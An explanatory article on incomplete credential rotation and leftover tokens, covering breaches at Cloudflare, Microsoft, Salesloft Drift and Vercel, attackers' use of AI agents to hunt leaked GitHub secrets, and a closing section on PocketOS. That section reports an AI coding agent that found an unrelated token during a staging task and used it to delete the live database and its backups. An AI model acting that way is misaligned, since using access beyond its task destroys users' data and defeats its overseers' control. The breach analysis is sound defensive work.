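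The intruder still had a set of Cloudflare's credentials. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, puts the number of leaked credentials in the thousands but does not explain how the Okta breach exposed so many. Cloudflare meant to rotate all of them but missed one service token and three service accounts because it mistakenly believed they were unused. An Okta spokesperson told Tara Seals of Dark Reading that Okta had advised customers on 19 October to rotate credentials. Cloudflare accepts that the failure was its own.

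Three of the four gave access to Atlassian products that Cloudflare used internally: Jira for tracking bugs and tasks, Confluence for its wiki and Bitbucket for source code.

| Credential | What it opened |
|---|---|
| Service token for Moveworks | Remote access to the Atlassian system through Cloudflare's gateway |
| Service account for Smartsheet | Jira, with administrator rights |
| Service account for Bitbucket | Source code |
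| Service account for an Amazon cloud environment | A separate environment behind Cloudflare's app marketplace, with no customer or sensitive data |

Moveworks and Smartsheet are outside suppliers, and it was through another supplier's connection that Cloudflare lost data in the Salesloft Drift theft of 2025.

### Ten days inside Cloudflare

The intruder began testing the credentials on 14 November, so Cloudflare had almost four weeks to prevent the second breach by replacing the last four. The intruder failed to log in to Cloudflare's Okta system and customer dashboard but got into the Amazon account. The next day the intruder used the Moveworks token to get through the gateway and then the Smartsheet account to get into Jira and Confluence. Replacing either credential would probably have blocked that route.

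The intruder searched the wiki for words such as "secret" and "token", and opened 202 of its 194,100 pages and 36 of more than two million Jira tickets. The intruder chose what to read, and the tickets covered subjects such as secret rotation, ways to bypass multi-factor login and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach.

On 16 November the intruder used the Smartsheet account's administrator rights to create another account that looked like an ordinary employee's, as a way back in if Cloudflare closed the Smartsheet one. On 22 November the intruder used the same rights to install Sliver, a tool for controlling a computer remotely, on the Atlassian server. Prince and colleagues do not explain why Smartsheet needed such broad rights. If the account had had narrower rights, the intruder could still have read tickets but would have found it harder to create users or install software.

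Over the next day the intruder viewed 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 code repositories and copied 76 of them to the Atlassian server. Cloudflare could not confirm that the copies had left the server but treated them as stolen. Most of the 76 dealt with backups, remote access, identity or how Cloudflare ran its global network. A few contained encrypted secrets, which Cloudflare replaced.

At 15:58 on 23 November the intruder added the Smartsheet account to an administrator group, and two minutes later an automated alert reached the security team. Prince and colleagues mention no earlier alert, although the intruder had been using the Atlassian system on and off for eight days. Reading tickets may not have looked unusual, because the account had permission to read them.

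Staff deactivated the Smartsheet account 35 minutes after the alert, but the intruder no longer needed it. Staff took another 48 minutes to find and close the account the intruder had created for an invented employee, and they did not remove Sliver until the next day. Replacing a credential is not enough once an intruder has used it to create other ways in.

Access controls, firewall rules and hardware security keys kept the intruder out of Cloudflare's other systems, including a console server at a São Paulo data centre that had not yet opened. Cloudflare found no sign that the intruder had reached customer data or its global network. CrowdStrike, a security company that Cloudflare hired to investigate independently, found nothing Cloudflare had missed.

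Cloudflare then replaced every production credential, more than 5,000. It examined 4,893 systems for traces of the intruder, reinstalled the software on every machine in its global network and returned the São Paulo equipment to its manufacturers. Much of its technical staff worked on this from 27 November to 5 January. Cloudflare believes a government was behind the attack, which helps explain the scale of the response.

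### The arithmetic of incomplete rotation

Cloudflare replaced 5,000 credentials after the November breach. That count is separate from the "thousands" that leaked in October, for which it has given no exact number. If 5,000 had leaked, missing four would have made the October rotation 99.92% complete. With 2,000 it would have been 99.8% complete, and the rate would exceed 99.9% only if more than 4,000 had leaked. An intruder with the whole set can try each credential until one works, so even a very high completion rate gives little protection if the remaining credentials give access to something valuable.

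Suppose staff have the same small, independent chance, p, of missing each of n credentials. Their chance of missing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 5,000 credentials and an error rate of 0.08%, which would produce four misses on average, that chance is about 1.8%. To have a 99% chance of missing none, they would need an error rate of about one in 500,000, which few people can achieve when working through a list by hand.

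However, Cloudflare missed all four credentials because it believed they were unused, so a rule to revoke any exposed credential that seems unused could have caught them all. Revoking a credential does no harm if it really is unused. If it is in use, some program stops working and its owner complains, which at least reveals who was using it. In practice, staff are likely to do the opposite and leave these credentials alone, because nobody asks for replacements, as they would for credentials known to be in use, and making them looks like wasted work.

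Staff also have good reason to fear that replacing a credential will break something. In March 2025 a Cloudflare team rotating the credentials of its R2 storage service installed the new ones in a development version by mistake, then deleted the old ones, which the live service still needed. For 67 minutes, every attempt to store data and about 35% of attempts to read it failed. Jones (2025), in *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*, blamed the length of the outage on the difficulty of seeing which credential the service was using. Cloudflare now logs part of the credential's ID and requires staff to check that the new one is in use before they delete the old one. Similar logs could show whether a supposedly unused credential is really idle, although one needed only for a year-end job might look idle for eleven months.

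Rotation can also fail because it takes too long. In late February 2026 attackers stole a privileged token from Trivy, an open-source security scanner maintained by Aqua Security. The Trivy team rotated its credentials on 1 March, but Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) acknowledges that the rotation was "not fully comprehensive". On 19 March the attackers used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious version of the scanner, which stole secrets from the machines that ran it.

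The public vulnerability record, OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), adds that the team did not revoke all the old credentials at once. The rotation lasted a few days, during which the attackers could have used a token that still worked to steal the new secrets. If a team replaces one key on Monday and another on Thursday, and the second key can read the place where the first is stored, an intruder holding the second can collect the new first key on Tuesday. The intruder would then still have a working key after the team had replaced every credential. To prevent this, the team has to revoke all the old credentials before it issues new ones, and accept that some programs will stop working in between.

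## Microsoft, 2024: a forgotten test application

In November 2023, an intruder got into Microsoft by guessing the password to an old test account. The intruder used the account to reach an old test application, which still had enough permissions in Microsoft's main systems to open senior executives' email.

Microsoft calls the intruder Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, cut off the group's access to the mailboxes on or about the next day and told the public on 19 January. It says only that the intrusion began in "late November". Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-19 MICROSOFT CORP Cybersecurity Incident* (2024), which reproduces Microsoft's filings to the US securities regulator, gives 27 November. If that date is right, the intrusion went undetected for 46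 days.

### From a test password to executives' email

The fullest description is in Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024). The group began with password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. To avoid notice, it targeted a limited number of accounts, made few attempts on each and sent them through home internet connections that ordinary people were also using. It guessed the password of an account that did not require a second login factor. The account was in a test tenant (a tenant is an organisation's separate area of a cloud service, with its own users, applications and permissions).

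The group used this account to find and take over an old OAuth application, also built for testing, that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. It then created new OAuth applications and a user account to approve them in the corporate environment. It used the test application to give the new ones a role that allows access to mailboxes in Exchange, Microsoft's email system. The group then used the new applications to log in to Exchange and collect the mail.

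The extra applications gave the group a second way in. If Microsoft had only reset the test account's password in December, those applications would have kept working, much as the invented employee's account at Cloudflare stayed active after the service account that created it was disabled.

In its first notice, Microsoft (2024) wrote that the group had used "the account's permissions" to reach the mailboxes, and did not mention an application. A second authentication factor on the account would have blocked this route, but the test application would have kept its authority, and the next person to reach it could have used it. Someone reading only that notice might miss this and conclude that the second factor would have solved the problem.

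Microsoft has not listed the application's permissions, so outside analysts have inferred them from what the group did. *Midnight Blizzard attack on Microsoft corporate environment*, from the cloud-security company Wiz, infers that the test application could create and change other applications. This assumes that the group used the test application, not the user account, to create the new ones. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing your Microsoft environment after the Midnight Blizzard attack* suggests that the test application could also assign permissions or administrator roles, which would amount to control of the corporate tenant. The part about permissions has stronger support, because Microsoft states that the test application granted the mailbox role.

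The test application may therefore never have had permission to read email itself. An auditor who listed every application with mailbox access could have missed the test application, which was able to grant that access.

Microsoft found the intrusion in its logs by comparing how applications were reading mail with what it knew of the group's habits. Few companies know a Russian intelligence service's habits that well. Searching for a suspicious internet address, which exposed the intruder at Okta, would have been little use because the group kept changing addresses. Microsoft advises other companies, among other things, to set an alert for when an application receives the full mailbox role. That looks like a better point to catch an intruder, since it comes before any mail is read and few applications should need the role. Microsoft does not say whether it had such an alert itself.

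### Why the application still had its permissions

An application in Microsoft's login service can have entries in several tenants. *Principal Problems* (Robinson, 2026) explains that the application's registration is separate from its identity in other tenants. The registration is in the tenant of whoever built the application, and holds the credentials the application uses to log in. Each tenant that approves the application gets a local entry, called a service principal, and the permissions attach to that entry. So the credentials and the permissions can be in different tenants, with different administrators.

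Wiz and the Cloud Security Alliance both interpret the Microsoft case this way, with the application registered in the test tenant but holding permissions in the corporate one. A corporate administrator could have seen that the application was approved without seeing that only a guessable password protected its credentials.

A larger example came in October 2026, when an intruder obtained the credential for a backup application sold by ConnectWise, a supplier to IT service firms. The application needed read access to customers' mail and files to copy them, and write access to restore them. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) reports that the credential was stored in ConnectWise's own tenant and that the intruder used it to request access in one customer's tenant after another, a few seconds apart. No user, device or second factor was involved.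 The security company Huntress had confirmed 162 affected tenants by the following day, and Fernando's *Entra Multi-Tenant App Mistakes Every SaaS Builder and Admin Should Know* later gives Huntress's count as 173. ConnectWise was still selling its application, while Microsoft's was a leftover, but in both cases an intruder who controlled the application in one tenant gained its permissions in another.

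The permissions belong to the application, so they remain when its creator leaves. This is deliberate and usually sensible, because a company does not want its backups to stop when the administrator who set them up changes jobs. The permissions also remain if the team deletes the code and switches off the server, since neither step changes the application's entry in the corporate tenant. Even an expired secret leaves them in place, and anyone who can edit the registration can add a new secret. To retire the application, somebody has to delete it or remove its permissions, which requires knowing that it exists and where it was approved.

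The word "test" described the application's intended use but didn't limit what it could do, because the corporate tenant checks only an application's permissions. Microsoft has not explained how a test application came to have such broad ones. Splunk's *Hunting M365 Invaders* considers it likely that somebody granted them before the attack. A team may have been testing account-management software, which needs permission to manage accounts, and wanted to try it on a real directory. The label may also explain why an application with such wide authority was behind one of the weaker logins, since companies protect test systems less because they expect to find nothing valuable in them.

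According to Microsoft, if the same team set up the test tenant today, mandatory policy would ensure that logins required a second factor. Microsoft had evidently not applied that policy to the old tenant. Similarly, GSA found it easier to write procedures for future bots than to review existing ones. In January 2024, Microsoft promised to apply its current standards to its older systems immediately, "even when these changes might cause disruption to existing business processes". It advised other organisations to review the privileges of every user and application, and to look most closely at identities that are unrecognised or no longer in use.

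### What the stolen email led to

The group opened a very small percentage of Microsoft's corporate mailboxes, including those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff. At first it searched them for information about itself. As of 19 January, Microsoft had no evidence that the group had reached source code, production systems or customers' environments.

Microsoft (2024) reported that by 8 March the group was using information from the stolen email to try to get into more systems, and had already got into some of the company's source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft still had no evidence of a breach in the systems it hosts for customers. But some customers had emailed it passwords or other secrets, and the group was trying to use them. The group had also increased its password spraying in February to as much as ten times January's volume.

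US government agencies were among those customers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the defence of civilian federal networks, wrote in its emergency directive *ED 24-02* that the theft of the agencies' correspondence with Microsoft was a "grave and unacceptable risk". The directive required agencies that learned of exposed credentials to act immediately. They also had until 30 April to reset credentials in the associated applications, check the logs for misuse and deactivate any of those applications they no longer used. CISA (2024) made the directive public on 11 April and warned that organisations outside the government might also be affected.

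In March, Microsoft told the securities regulator that the incident had not materially affected its operations. That statement covers Microsoft's business, but agencies and customers had to do much of the work of replacing exposed credentials. If a customer had emailed a password to a Microsoft engineer years earlier to get a fault fixed, and the password still worked, it was also a leftover credential, one that neither of them had reason to remember.

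### Agents that search public code

Midnight Blizzard is a patient and well-funded group, and in 2023 it had to find the test application and work out what the application could do. AI agents can now do some of this work. In 2025, malware called "s1ngularity" hijacked AI tools that programmers had installed on their own machines and used them to search for secrets. Microsoft estimates that the attack leaked about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims.

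In early 2026, Microsoft still thought attacks by agents were uncommon. Its *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes attackers using language models for tasks such as researching published software flaws. VPN Central's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage* reports the company's view that abuse of agents was at an early stage and not yet widespread. In April, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* still described humans as typically involved in AI-assisted attacks.

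Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that by November attackers were using ARTEX to search GitHub, the largest public code store, for the secrets of OAuth applications. ARTEX is an open-source framework that uses AI agents for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. When the agents found a working secret, they logged in as the application and continued the attack inside the organisation.

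*Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (David Jones, 2026) reports that Microsoft traced a series of logins, beginning on 28 October, from a single internet address into several organisations' tenants. In one case the attackers took data and further credentials from the victim's cloud storage and its store of protected secrets, and used its AI services heavily. A day before Microsoft's report, the security company Todyl had described an overlapping campaign from the same address, with victims in various sectors (Jones, 2026, *Attacker abuses Microsoft Entra ID to target downstream MSP clients*).

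*AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an intrusion in which an agent first withdrew protected data five minutes after starting its search. When a batch of requests failed, the agent used the errors to correct them and succeeded about 28 seconds later without human help. The agent reached the data in less time than Cloudflare's staff had needed to deactivate one account after an alert.

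Other attackers have adopted the same framework. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups, including the Chinese state group Salt Typhoon, that have abused it to speed up work they were already doing. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the ConnectWise intrusion to another of the six, Storm-0940. These reports establish that several capable groups use agents, but they give no rates, such as the share of exposed secrets that agents find or the share of their attempts that succeed.

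### The chance that nobody notices

GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, wrote and sponsored the Help Net Security article. The article argues that the change is in the time between a leak and its first abuse. The five-minute case does not measure that time, because timing began when the agent started searching, and the secret may already have been public for a day or for years. The article also cites an FBI alert on intrusions that took less than three hours from initial targeting to privileged access, and that figure has the same limitation. Both figures show how little time defenders have once an attacker starts. How long a secret stays undiscovered depends on how many attackers are searching and how thoroughly.

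Agents probably shorten that period too, because they make searching easier. Tedium used to give a secret in an abandoned project some protection, since somebody had to find it, work out which application it belonged to and decide whether the effort was worthwhile. GitGuardian counted about 45 attack frameworks built on agents, of which only four include a dedicated tool for finding secrets. Its researchers concluded that the others can find them with general abilities such as running commands and reading web pages. They tested one such framework on a simulated repository with nine planted credentials, some on side branches or in the record of past changes, which programmers often forget when they delete a password from the current version of a file.

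Old secrets are the most vulnerable to this change. Suppose an exposed secret has a 0.1% chance each day of being found and used. The cumulative chance is about 3% over a month and 97% over ten years. If easier searching raises the daily chance to 1%, the cumulative chance reaches 97% in one year. These rates are only illustrative, but an owner who has left a secret in public code for nine years without trouble can't infer much about the tenth year.

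An organisation should therefore assume that somebody will find any working secret in public code. There is weaker evidence that attackers will find leftovers that were never public, such as Microsoft's test application. Outsiders cannot find these by searching GitHub, and the attackers in the November reports began with an exposed secret. But once inside, an agent can list applications and try out permissions far faster than a person, and Midnight Blizzard did this before such agents were available.

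Agents can also be easier to detect than a careful human intruder. The attackers in the November campaign used one address, and their agent produced a burst of failed requests, whereas Midnight Blizzard spread its attempts over many home connections. Todyl and Microsoft both published their findings within nine days of the first logins Microsoft reported. But a burst of errors only helps the victim if someone is watching the application's logins, and a forgotten application probably has no one who would recognize an unexpected login.

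Defenders can run the same kind of search before attackers do. Microsoft offers an agent-based tool that finds credentials in ordinary text, which could include emails like those Midnight Blizzard stole. Someone must still revoke the credentials it finds, and if they belong to an application left over from an old test, there may be nobody to ask what revoking them would break.

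## Salesloft Drift, 2025, and Vercel, 2026: tokens held by AI vendors

Midnight Blizzard had to find one forgotten application inside a single company, but an intruder who breaks into an AI vendor may find working tokens for hundreds of companies there.

An AI product that answers a company's website visitors or edits its documents needs access to the company's systems. Customers usually grant that access through OAuth, and the vendor stores the tokens so the product can keep working when nobody is logged in. An intruder who copies the stored tokens gets the vendor's access to every customer without attacking any of them. If an OAuth provider also requires the application's own secret, the vendor has to store that too, so the intruder may find both.

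Intruders stole tokens in this way from Salesloft in 2025 and from Context.ai in 2026. The vendors failed to keep the tokens safe, the tokens allowed too much access, and in the second case a single employee had agreed to that access. No language model misbehaved in either case.

### How the intruder got Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams, owned by the software company Salesloft. It appears as a chat icon on a company's website. CyberScoop reported that Drift could connect to 58 outside tools. One was Salesforce, where many companies keep their records of customers, sales and support requests.

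Salesloft described the breach in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, based on an investigation by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. Between March and June 2025, the intruder had access to the GitHub account where Salesloft stored its code, and downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. The intruder then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems.

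Mandiant's final summary adds that the intruder searched for secrets using GitHub personal access tokens, which let a person or program into GitHub without a password. The intruder also took code, along with secrets stored in environment variables, the named settings that a program reads when it runs. Salesloft has not explained how the intruder first got into GitHub or moved from there to Amazon. A secret found in the code is a plausible route to Amazon, since the clean-up included replacing secrets found in the code. Salesloft also stopped using personal access tokens to access its GitHub account.

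Mandiant dates the start of the intrusion to 22 March, almost twenty weeks before the first known theft from a customer. Salesloft could have noticed the guest user or the unfamiliar workflows during that time, but its customers couldn't have detected the intrusion because nothing had yet happened in their own systems.

### Ten days of thefts, then a mass revocation

The thefts from Salesforce ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the intruder counted the records in a customer's system and exported them in bulk. The intruder then searched the stolen text for further credentials, including passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and his colleagues at Google concluded that stealing these credentials was the main purpose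 of the campaign. Support cases are a good place to look for credentials because customers paste in keys and logs when reporting a fault, as Microsoft's customers had done by email.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, and that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that they were affected. Google's figure includes possible victims, and the smaller one depends on which companies had finished investigating and chosen to speak, so neither is a count of organisations that lost data. A Google Cloud spokesperson told AJC that the stolen data certainly contained victims' secrets (*At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm*, 2025).

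On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active token that connected Drift to Salesforce. This prevented further thefts but did not interrupt any reported theft, because the latest theft that Google dated was on 18 August.

OAuth made this part of the response easier because Salesloft could invalidate the tokens centrally. A vendor cannot quickly cancel thousands of API keys, and customers who had connected Drift to another service with an API key had to revoke the key at that service themselves.

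However, the revocation was too narrow. In its first notice, Salesloft told customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce that the problem did not affect them. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email feature and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. Google revoked those tokens itself and advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised.

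The first notice also asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would have put a new token in Drift's store. Mandiant later dated the end of the intrusion to 5 September, the day Salesloft took Drift offline. Nobody has reported a theft using a replacement token, but customers who reconnected promptly gave new tokens to a vendor that had not yet removed the intruder. The Trivy team had run the same risk by rotating its credentials slowly.

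### What Cloudflare lost

Cloudflare used Drift so that visitors to its website could contact it. It had already lost internal documents and code in 2023 through unrotated supplier credentials. Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline of what the intruder did with the Drift connection.

The intruder logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on the evening of 12 August and listed the types of record it held. Over the next two days, they examined the structure of the support cases, counted accounts, contacts and users, and checked how many requests the system would accept. After a break of nearly 48 hours, the intruder returned and counted the cases again.

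The main theft began at 11:11:56 on 17 August, when an export job copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in three minutes and 22 seconds. The intruder deleted the job 24 seconds after it finished, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs. The stolen data included the subject and text of each case and the customer's contact details. It did not include attachments, which might have contained full traffic recordings like those stolen from Okta.

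Cloudflare does not ask customers to send secrets in support cases, but some had. Its staff wrote tools to search the stolen text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. They saw no suspicious use of the tokens but replaced them all. Cloudflare could not find and replace other secrets, such as a customer's database password, so it told customers to treat anything they had ever put in a case as compromised.

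One entry in the timeline suggests that the intruder quickly tested credentials found in stolen data. On 9 August, three days before getting into Cloudflare's Salesforce system, the intruder tested a Cloudflare customer's token with a tool for finding and checking secrets. The token was invalid. Cloudflare does not know where it came from but suggests it could have been in data stolen from another Drift customer.

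Cloudflare learned of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August, six days after the export and three days after the mass revocation. Cloudflare's customers, whose secrets were in the cases, learned of it on 2 September. A customer who had never used Drift therefore had an exposed token for 16 days without knowing to replace it.

### Access that a chat agent did not need

Cloudflare does not list the permissions it had given Drift. A sales chat agent might reasonably look up a visitor and record an enquiry, but it is hard to see why it would need to export years of support correspondence. After the theft, Cloudflare advised giving outside applications only the permissions they need and not connecting them through administrators' accounts. With narrower permissions, the intruder would still have had a valid token but could have taken much less data.

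Restricting the token to Drift's internet addresses might have stopped the intruder from using it. According to Clari/Salesloft, all genuine Drift traffic came from a known list of addresses. Larsen and colleagues published 20 addresses linked to the campaign, 18 of which belonged to Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. A customer's Salesforce system that accepted the token only from Drift's addresses would have refused all 20. But the intruder had also reached Drift's own cloud environment and might have been able to send requests from there. The restriction would still have made the thefts harder and put more of the activity where Salesloft could see it.

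Cloudflare disconnected every outside application from Salesforce, issued new secrets and began replacing them weekly. The intruder had access to Cloudflare's data for five days, so weekly replacement might or might not have ended that access before the export.

Other customers lost less because they had connected fewer systems to Drift, or had stopped using it, before anyone knew of an intrusion. Elastic, a search software company, found that its Salesforce system was untouched but that one mailbox connected to Drift's email feature had been exposed. Sophos used Drift without connecting it to Salesforce, and its Secureworks business had retired Drift and all its connections in April, four months before the thefts (Sophos, 2025).

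The thefts may also have led to a second round. Gainsight, which sells software for managing customer relationships, was one of the companies hit through Drift. In November 2025 Salesforce warned that intruders might have used Gainsight's connection to reach its customers' data. Google knew of more than 200 Salesforce systems that might be affected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gainsight breach compromises major tech firms’ Salesforce instances* (2025). Denis Calderone, quoted in Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025), said the first breach exposed Gainsight and so its customers. That fits the order of events and the intruder's search for credentials, but he does not identify the credential that would prove the link.

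### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

Drift's customers were companies that had chosen to use it, but attackers reached Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for software developers, through a vendor with which it had no contract.

In June 2025 Context.ai released an "AI Office Suite" for individual users. Its AI agents could build documents and spreadsheets and, if users allowed it, act in their other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) states that Vercel was not a customer, but that at least one Vercel employee appeared to have signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings appeared to have let the employee grant these permissions for the company's Google Workspace, which holds its email, calendars and files.

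The attack probably began with malware. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) found records showing that the malware Lumma Stealer infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February 2026 and copied logins for Google Workspace and several developer services. The employee had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox. Hudson Rock, which sells data on such infections, called it "highly probable" that the intruder got in this way, because the company had no other such infection on record for Context.ai.

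Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) marks the infection as confirmed, citing Hudson Rock, CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* and Context.ai. But CyberScoop attributes the finding to Hudson Rock, and Context.ai's statement of 19 April does not mention malware. Hudson Rock is therefore the only original source, and its claim is an inference, though a reasonable one.

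In March, Context.ai found and stopped an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired CrowdStrike, told one customer it believed was affected, and shut down both the environment and the whole consumer product. It did not learn until April, using information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown.

Those tokens became orphaned credentials when the product closed, because Google had issued them and would keep accepting them. If Context.ai had revoked every token then, it might have protected Vercel, unless the intruder had already used the employee's token to get further. Neither company has published the date when that happened.

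The intruder used the token to take over the employee's Google account and then the employee's Vercel account. The intruder then entered Vercel's internal systems and decrypted secrets that customers had stored there, according to Vercel (2026). Vercel has not explained how the intruder got from the Google account to the Vercel account. Trend Micro suggests the intruder might have used Vercel's single sign-on, found credentials in email or files, or gone through another connected tool.

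An ordinary password change or a second login factor would not have stopped the intruder from using the token. Vercel's administrators could have blocked the application or restricted which permissions employees could grant to outside tools. Google Workspace also lists the applications that employees have connected, so administrators could have seen the grant. Trend Micro recommends treating each such application as a supplier, reviewing it before approval and checking it regularly afterwards.

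CyberScoop noted that Vercel and Context.ai each put at least some of the blame on the other, and both have a point. Context.ai lost the tokens, but a Vercel employee had granted one of them wide access, and Vercel's settings allowed that grant to take effect for a work account. The employee may not have seen this as a decision on Vercel's behalf, since the tool was a standalone product for individuals. An agent meant to handle any task also gives its user little basis for refusing a particular permission.

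Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said he strongly suspected that AI had significantly accelerated the attackers, who moved quickly and knew Vercel's systems well. Trend Micro describes evidence that might support this, such as queries that adapt to errors, but notes that ordinary scripts could account for some of the speed. Vercel has published no such evidence. Even if Rauch is right, the attackers used AI as a tool, and Context.ai's agents did nothing wrong.

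### Why "sensitive" secrets were protected

Vercel's customers store secrets such as database passwords and payment keys as environment variables, which Vercel supplies to their programs. At the time of the attack, customers could mark a variable as "sensitive". The intruder read variables that were not marked, and Vercel has reported no theft of marked variables.

Vercel's *Sensitive environment variables are now available* states that Vercel encrypted all environment variables but could decrypt sensitive ones only during builds, when it prepares a customer's program to run. It could decrypt the others whenever an authorised person asked to see them. Encryption protects a value from someone who steals the disk, but not from an intruder using an account for which the system will decrypt it. No function would show a sensitive variable's value to an employee, so taking over an employee's account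 did not let an intruder read it.

Trend Micro describes the unmarked variables as unencrypted in storage, but it also reports Rauch's statement that Vercel encrypted every variable, and Vercel describes an intruder decrypting them. Vercel's explanation fits the events better. It also implies a limit to the protection, because a program must receive its secrets in readable form, and an intruder able to change the program could probably make it reveal them.

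The mark was off by default. Developers had to know about the option and turn it on for each secret, such as a payment key, so many secrets probably went unmarked. Under the old rules, customers also could not mark development variables as sensitive, so a developer who used the same key for development and for the live service could have protected one copy and left the other readable.

Vercel has since replaced the optional mark with a required choice. According to Vercel's *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types*, a customer adding a variable must choose "Config", which authorised people can read later, or "Secret", which nobody can read after it is saved. Vercel's *Config and Secret environment variables*, updated in August 2026, adds that customers can now use secrets in development too, and that a team can require different values for its live service.

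These changes are an improvement, because a developer can no longer leave a key readable by overlooking an option. But someone in a hurry can still choose "Config" so they can check the value later. Vercel also dropped a policy that let a team require every new production variable to be marked sensitive. That policy hid harmless settings too, but it did not depend on each developer making the right choice.

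### Vercel's bulletin, April to October 2026

Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April and told a "limited subset" of customers to replace their credentials immediately. One customer, Andrey Zagoruiko, reported that OpenAI had alerted him on 10 April to a leaked API key that he said he had stored only at Vercel. OpenAI normally sends such alerts when it finds a key somewhere public. Trend Micro treats this as a single unconfirmed report, and the alert is not evidence that Vercel knew of the breach nine days before announcing it. If the report is accurate, at least one stolen secret was already circulating before customers had a reason to replace theirs.

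Trend Micro first dated the start of the breach to June 2024, which would have meant 22 months of undetected access. On 21 April it corrected the date to February 2026 and reduced its estimate of how many customers had secrets exposed. The original date was already doubtful because Context.ai did not release the office suite until June 2025. The corrected period of about two months runs from the infection at Context.ai to Vercel's announcement, so it is longer than the time the intruder spent inside Vercel.

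By 23 April Vercel had searched more of its logs and found two further groups of affected customers, both small. The first had accounts compromised in the same incident. The second showed signs of compromise that appeared unrelated and did not seem to have started at Vercel. In CyberScoop's *Vercel attack fallout expands to more customers and third-party systems*, Rauch linked the wider activity to malware that searches computers for keys to Vercel and other providers. He said attackers who had a key rapidly listed the variables not marked as sensitive. Marking variables as sensitive therefore mattered even for customers whose keys were stolen elsewhere.

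Customers who replaced an exposed secret also had to redeploy their programs. Trend Micro warned that versions already running on Vercel would keep using the old value until then. A customer who revoked the old key before redeploying risked an outage like the one Cloudflare's storage service had suffered. Vercel also warned that deleting a project or an account was not enough, because the stolen database password would still open the database, which was usually at another company.

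The bulletin lists no new findings after April. On 16 October Vercel added that all remediation was complete and closed the incident. It has never published how many customers were affected or how many secrets were exposed. Trend Micro estimates that a Vercel project commonly has 10 to 30 variables, so a company with 50 projects might store 500 to 1,500 credentials there, although some variables hold only harmless settings. Even a "limited subset" of customers could therefore have held a large number of keys to other systems.

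Within days of that closure, another hosting company, Railway, lost customers' secrets. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how an intruder got into Railway's systems on 20 October and decrypted variables belonging to at most 1.85% of its workspaces, or about 100,000. The intruder chained several exploits and did not need an employee to authorize an outside tool. The same month, a breach at the AI coding company OpenCode may have exposed AI service keys stored by 1.4% of its users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). Stricter rules on what employees may connect would have closed the route into Vercel, but they would not have protected customers whose secrets a vendor already held.

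## PocketOS, 2026: an agent that found and used the wrong token

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent working for PocketOS found a token made for another purpose and used it to delete the company's live database. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Nobody attacked the company, whereas in the breaches described so far an outsider set out to misuse a credential.

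### The deletion

The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its systems at Railway, a hosting company. The main account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. Crane wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into credentials that did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a block of disk storage attached to a program. Deleting a volume requires a token, so the agent looked for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single request containing a delete command and the volume's ID. The volume held the production database, the one customers were using, and Railway deleted it together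 with the attached backups. Crane said this took nine seconds.

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how insurers might treat such losses, gives a slightly different order of events from Crane's. In the paper, the agent searched the code for a way forward and came across the token, whereas in Crane's account it had already decided what to do and went looking for a key to do it. Crane's post reproduces the delete command and the agent's later explanation, but not the log of the steps in between, which would show which account is right.

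It is also unclear why an agent working in staging deleted a production volume. The agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. It may have had the wrong ID, or one ID may have covered both environments. Neither Crane's post nor Railway's reply settles this.

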